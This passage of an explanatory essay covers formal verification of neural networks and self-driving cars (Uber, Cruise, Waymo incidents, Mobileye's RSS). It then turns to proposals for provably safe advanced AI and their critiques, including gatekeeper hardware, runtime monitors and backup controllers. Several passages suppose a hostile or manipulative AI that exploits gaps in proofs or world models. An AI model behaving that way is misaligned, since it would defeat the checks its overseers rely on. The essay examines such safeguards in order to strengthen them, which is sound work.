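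The competition's organisers accept that the result of a borderline case can still depend on details of the arithmetic. They run each reported counterexample through one fixed version of the network software. If the input is valid but the output misses the forbidden region by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it gets full points, and so does any tool that reported a proof that no counterexample exists.

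Tools also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 entrants received at least one penalty for a wrong answer or a missing counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, received one. Agate received 955, which its developer blames on a late bug in how it reported counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none in the main results, although its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding agent. A clean record is weak evidence that a tool is sound, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance and can reject a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, as a proof kernel does.

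### Nobody can define a pedestrian

Local robustness became a popular property partly because it can be stated without formally defining what an image shows. An engineer would like to prove that a car's vision system recognises every pedestrian, but that requires a formal statement of which arrays of pixels show one. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016, since revised), Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry call a formal definition of each kind of road user "extremely difficult, if not impossible". Developers instead use labelled photographs, which specify the right answer only for those photographs.

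Without such a definition, engineers also can't use assume-guarantee reasoning in the normal way. They might prove that the brakes work if the vision system reports every obstacle, but they have no specification to verify the vision system against.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest starting with a rule for the whole car, such as "keep at least a minimum distance from any object", which doesn't require defining what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers can then work backwards to find which perception errors would break that rule. Missing an object 200 metres away may be harmless for a while, but the same error at 20 metres may not be. *VerifAI* (2019), a toolkit that came out of this work, applies the approach by running the perception software inside a simulated car and checking how the complete system behaves. It searches for failures, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

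Another approach describes the scene with a few physical quantities and uses a second network to draw it. In one of the problems Ladner and colleagues report, a generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, and another network estimates that distance from the image. The tools have to prove that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance. The best tools proved 8 of 21 such properties and disproved 12. Such a proof has a precise meaning, but it covers only pictures the generator can draw, so it doesn't cover a person pushing a bicycle if the generator never draws one.

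A third approach replaces the definition with a measured error rate. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which derives a limit on future errors from a sample of past ones. In the technique's simplest form, if engineers measure the error on 999 images, there is at least a 99.9 per cent chance that the error on the next image will be no larger than the largest in the sample. This assumes that the next image comes from the same conditions as the sample. Even then, if a camera takes ten images a second, the error could exceed the limit once every 100 seconds on average, which is far less reliable than aviation requires.

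### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then roughly 110 metres away, travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and firm braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres.

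The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

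The NTSB found that the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The missing statement about the world was obvious, since people cross roads everywhere. Engineers could have proved that the car avoids every path its software predicts, and the car could still have hit the pedestrian, because the software didn't predict her path. The NTSB named the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's safety culture.

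### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres.

Exponent, an engineering firm working for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to move out of traffic. The sensors had briefly picked up the woman's legs, but the software didn't keep tracking her. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

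Pulling over was a safety measure, like the shutdown of Ariane 5's inertial units, and it is the right response to many collisions. But a proof that Cruise's car pulls over after a side impact would not have shown whether the software could recognise a side impact.

### Waymo's school buses and the San Francisco power cut

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly failed to do so in Austin and Atlanta. The company finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026 the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations and Atlanta's schools nine. At least four of the Austin violations happened after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens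 investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings on a later case that also involved a person's mistake. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Even if the car had been proved to wait until a person confirmed that the way was clear, it would still have passed the bus, because the assistant had given that confirmation.

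In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the update. That is a bad sign, but it doesn't yet establish that the update failed, since a longer period or more driving after the update would also produce more incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public version of the document hides the total. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

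Waymo also says that it handles thousands of encounters with school buses every week, none of the Austin cases involved a collision, and its cars do better than human drivers. By its account, human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year, and the school district has since reduced that number. But human drivers make far more journeys, so the comparison needs violation rates, which the company's statement does not include.

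When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars had the opposite problem. They stopped and blocked other traffic. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, attribute this to confusion over the dark traffic lights. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day, but that they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant, and so many did this at once that a backlog formed. If this is right, each car was following a sensible rule that failed when too many cars needed help at the same time, much as Amazon's servers all tried to renew their leases at once.

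### Mobileye's formal driving rules

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a specification for driving in 2017. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns ideas such as "keep a safe distance" into formulas. For one car following another, the minimum distance is

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

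or zero if the result is negative. The rear car travels at v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to react, during which it may still accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. The required distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If the front car hits a parked lorry, it covers almost no distance while stopping, and the rear car would have needed about 65 metres. The rear car would crash even though it had obeyed the rule, because the front car slowed down faster than b_max.

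Other rules cover lane changes, right of way and blocked views. Mobileye's researchers proved that there are no collisions if every road user follows the rules, and that a car that follows them never causes a collision under the researchers' definition of blame. This is the argument W, S ⊢ R in a form that regulators and other companies can inspect. The proof covers only driving decisions and assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly.

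The road cases would have broken different parts of the argument:

| Case | Assumption or omission |
|---|---|
| Uber | The car knows where each object is and how it is moving |
| Cruise | The car knows what it has hit; the rules concern avoiding collisions rather than what to do after one |
| Waymo and school buses | Keeping safe distances is enough, though a car can do so and still pass a bus illegally |
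| Waymo in the power cut | A stationary car is acceptable, since it causes no collision |

Allowing for Uber's delay by adding one second to ρ in the example also raises the required distance from about 40 to 73 metres. A developer applying the formula would at least have had to state the delay and allow for it. That is an advantage of RSS, although it would not have fixed the faulty tracking. The power cut shows the same weakness as the level-crossing gate that is always down.

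Mobileye deals with perception separately, by combining sensing systems that are meant to fail independently. This reduces the testing each system needs, but Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to check whether the failures are independent. For example, several systems may have trouble detecting a dark figure on a wet night.

Even with perfect sensors, someone has to choose the numbers that a safety proof assumes. In January 2026 a child in Santa Monica ran out between cars near her school, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Waymo says that the car braked from 17 to under 6 miles per hour before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at 14, according to its own model. RSS would require the developer to state in advance how suddenly a hidden pedestrian might appear. If a child could step out 3 metres ahead, a car that reacts in half a second and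 brakes at 7 metres per second squared could stop in time only if it were travelling below about 9 miles per hour. A city could impose that limit beside every line of parked cars, or accept some risk and let traffic move faster, and a proof could be written for either choice.

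## Proposals to prove advanced AI systems safe, and the objections

Mobileye's proof covers driving decisions and assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. Some AI researchers want much broader proofs, about what an AI system more capable than people could do to the world. They argue that testing can't be enough for such a system, because it might exploit a weakness that no tester thought of.

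### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, rely on the fact that a proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. They point to a checker for ordinary mathematics that has only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore use a proof from an AI system they don't trust, as long as they understand the specification and the checker. The scheme would work roughly like this:

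1. People write a specification, with help from AI.
2. An AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. If a neural network has learned something useful, researchers or another AI system first extract it as ordinary code, because the inside of a network is too messy to verify easily.
3. Hardware that could do serious harm, such as AI processors, drones and DNA synthesis machines, acts only on programs or commands that come with a valid proof.
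4. The hardware detects tampering and erases the cryptographic keys it holds, so that an intruder can't use them.

Tegmark (2023) called this "provably safe AI" in the title of a talk later that year. He explained that he meant "provable" in the strong sense that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is sufficient for safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. So if a safety property has no proof, they say, there must be a way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find it. This argument works in principle for a computer considered on its own, although the proof may be too long for anyone to find. For a machine in the physical world, the axioms include the environment assumptions W. The lack of a proof then shows only that the property is violated in some world consistent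 with W, which may not be the real world.

Proponents would start with narrow specifications, for example that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, rather than with one such as "don't drive humanity extinct". Even the narrow example needs care, because a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials.

### A world model, a safety specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), whose 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, describes a broader family of methods. *Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, treats the 2023 proposal as one strategy within that family. Each method has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification.

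A much simplified power grid shows how the parts fit together. Let x be the difference, in hertz, between the grid's frequency and its target. With invented figures:

- World model: changes in supply and demand push the frequency by an amount d each second, with |d| ≤ 0.1, and power stations obey the controller.
- AI system: its commands halve the existing difference each second, so the next value of x is 0.5x + d.
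- Safety specification: |x| never exceeds 0.5.

The verifier can use the range |x| ≤ 0.2 as a certificate. If x is within that range now, the next value is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2, so x never leaves the range and the specification holds. For a real grid with a neural controller, a certificate would be far more complicated and an AI system might have to search for it, but checking it would still be much easier than finding it.

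In the terms used for the level crossing, the world model is W and the controller's promised behaviour is S. The safety specification, despite its name, is a formal version of the requirement R, because it covers the grid, not only the controller's outputs. The verifier has to show that W, S ⊢ R and that the controller meets S. If W is false, for example because a large power station fails and shifts the frequency by 0.6, the grid can still break the limit.

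Dalrymple and colleagues allow each part to be weaker or stronger, and rank the options on scales:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 3: causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
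| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that make the system fail | A sound bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider only the top three levels of the verifier scale strong enough for high assurance. A guarantee at those levels can be absolute or, as in aviation, a limit on the probability of harm. A single system can also mix levels, with a precise model of its sensors and a looser one of the people it interacts with.

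### The Safeguarded AI programme

The main public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that enforces such guarantees.

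ARIA has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it stopped a competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that £18 million moved from that work to software tools for modelling and proof.

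The second change was to drop a planned funding call for AI in physical systems and concentrate on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the speed of AI progress as the reason, and adds that this progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might not release dangerous models openly. Nora Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became technical adviser, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. Existing projects on physical systems will continue to their planned end. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight new projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.

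None of this shows that guarantees for physical systems are impossible, and ARIA doesn't say they are. But the programme will now produce less evidence about such guarantees, the most disputed part of the proposal. Formal methods already had a record in cybersecurity, partly from the HACMS exercises led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive.

### Can a world model be accurate enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, makes much the same objection as Smith, that proofs don't apply to the world itself. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal errors, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other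 80 per cent. The loss of Mars Polar Lander suggests that proofs wouldn't remove all of the software risk either, since its code would probably have passed a proof against the written specification.

Some people who fear advanced AI also make this objection. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of human extinction, makes the same point on a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, which answers "No". *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer Goertzel's point well by noting that current physics is accurate for the conditions in which AI systems operate, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. They concede that even perfect physics would not reveal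 whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells.

Dickson also writes that the proponents want to guarantee failure rates of 0 per cent. Martinez Suñe correctly replied that the 2024 paper accepts probabilities, although Tegmark's word "impossible" is closer to Dickson's description. But a small failure rate gives less protection against an attacker, who can keep trying. If a defence fails independently on 1 per cent of attempts, it has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts.

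Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how doubt about the model limits the guarantee. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification that someone has proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the grid model has one step per second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 92 per cent for a day but only 7 per cent for 30 days. To guarantee 99 per cent for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. Engineers would need some 460 years of error-free observation to be 99 per cent confident of that, by the calculation used earlier for aircraft. They can shorten the period by approving the system for a day at a time, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, but this helps only if they keep checking the model against what the grid actually did.

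The other answer is to make the model conservative, so that it includes more possibilities than will occur. Nobody can predict people's behaviour exactly, so the model can list a set of possible actions, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them. It is hard to decide how large the set should be. If W at the level crossing allowed trains of any speed, only a barrier that was always down would pass. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology. Hardly any answer from a chatbot is provably safe if the model lets a listener react in any way at all, but if the model leaves out some reactions, a manipulative system may cause one of them. Neither the paper nor the parts of the debate that followed offer a worked answer, which is a strong reason to begin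 with tasks that involve people as little as possible.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI system dangerous enough to take control must be able to plan reliably in the real world. But an attacker needs to predict only the consequences of one plan that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might choose. Dalrymple and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that any safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that other people can at least examine those beliefs if they are written down as a model.

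They also want to monitor the assumptions while the system runs, with a simpler backup controller ready to take over. Another critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* supported monitoring but thought it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is mistaken, because the guarantee holds only while W is true. But the backup has to act in time. In the grid example, detecting the power station's failure after one second is too late.

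Both sides expect AI to help with proofs. Dickson doubts it will help enough with modelling before AI systems become dangerous, since experts have already spent decades on models of physics and biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ. So far, AI systems have been more dependable at finding proofs than at writing complete specifications, which favours Dickson's view for now. Ammann accepts that trust will rest increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and the plan funds tools to help people inspect them.

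### Proofs about hardware that an adversary can reach

A proof about a machine also assumes that the machine in use is the one the proof describes. Dickson asks how a buyer could know this without taking the machine apart, and points out that a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot find out what is running at the other end. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware. The July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face is an example of a false assumption about the environment, because agents that were supposed to be isolated were not.

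Tegmark and Omohundro's remedy is hardware that erases its keys when it detects an intrusion, using many sensors for temperature, pressure, electric fields and other conditions. They want a proof that such a device detects every physically possible attack, but list this as an unsolved problem. They also mention a published attack in which someone hides a tiny extra component in a chip during manufacture. Sensors added later might never detect it. Hardware that disables itself also gives an attacker an easy way to shut it down.

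Omohundro has since described a more modest aim, which is to prove that adversaries "in a specified class" cannot break stated safety criteria. Engineers can prove this, but someone has to choose the class, and QBFT's faulty description of an attacker shows how easily that choice can be wrong. In a reply to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but not with Dickson's conclusions, because he expects attackers to become much stronger and proofs much easier to produce within a decade. Ammann's plan lists the link between a proof and the actual system as an open problem.

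### Screening orders for DNA

The two sides disagree most concretely about machines that make DNA to order. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to work only with a proof of safety. Dickson replies that predicting how a new virus would affect people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds estimated that learning the missing biology would take something like a thousand years of progress.

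A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposal was narrower, namely machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In fact the 2024 paper contains both versions. One passage mentions "certain pathogens", while a later example asks for a system that rejects any sequence people could use to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. The two need very different things:

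| | Certain pathogens | Any harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The machine never makes DNA from a list of known pathogens | The risk of harm from each order stays below a set limit |
| World model | How an order relates to the DNA that comes out | How molecules cause disease, and what people do with them |
| What engineers could prove now | The program rejects every order that matches the list under a stated rule | Very little beyond the program's own calculations |
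| What they would still assume | The list and the rule are adequate, and nobody has altered the machine | All of that, and that the biological model and its risk estimates are right |

Dickson is right about the broad version, though he exaggerates when he writes that only a complete simulation would do. A conservative rule could reject every sequence that experts don't already know to be harmless, without simulating anything. This would hinder medical researchers, who often need new sequences. A machine that refused every order would also satisfy both requirements in the table. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this by also requiring the system to accept sequences with beneficial uses, so someone has to define those too.

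The narrow version looks feasible, because a program that compares orders with a list is much simpler than many that teams have already verified. It would protect against programming errors and some attacks on the ordering software, but not against a dangerous sequence that the list and the rule don't cover. Engineers could prove the program correct for any list, so biologists could add a newly discovered pathogen without requiring a new proof.
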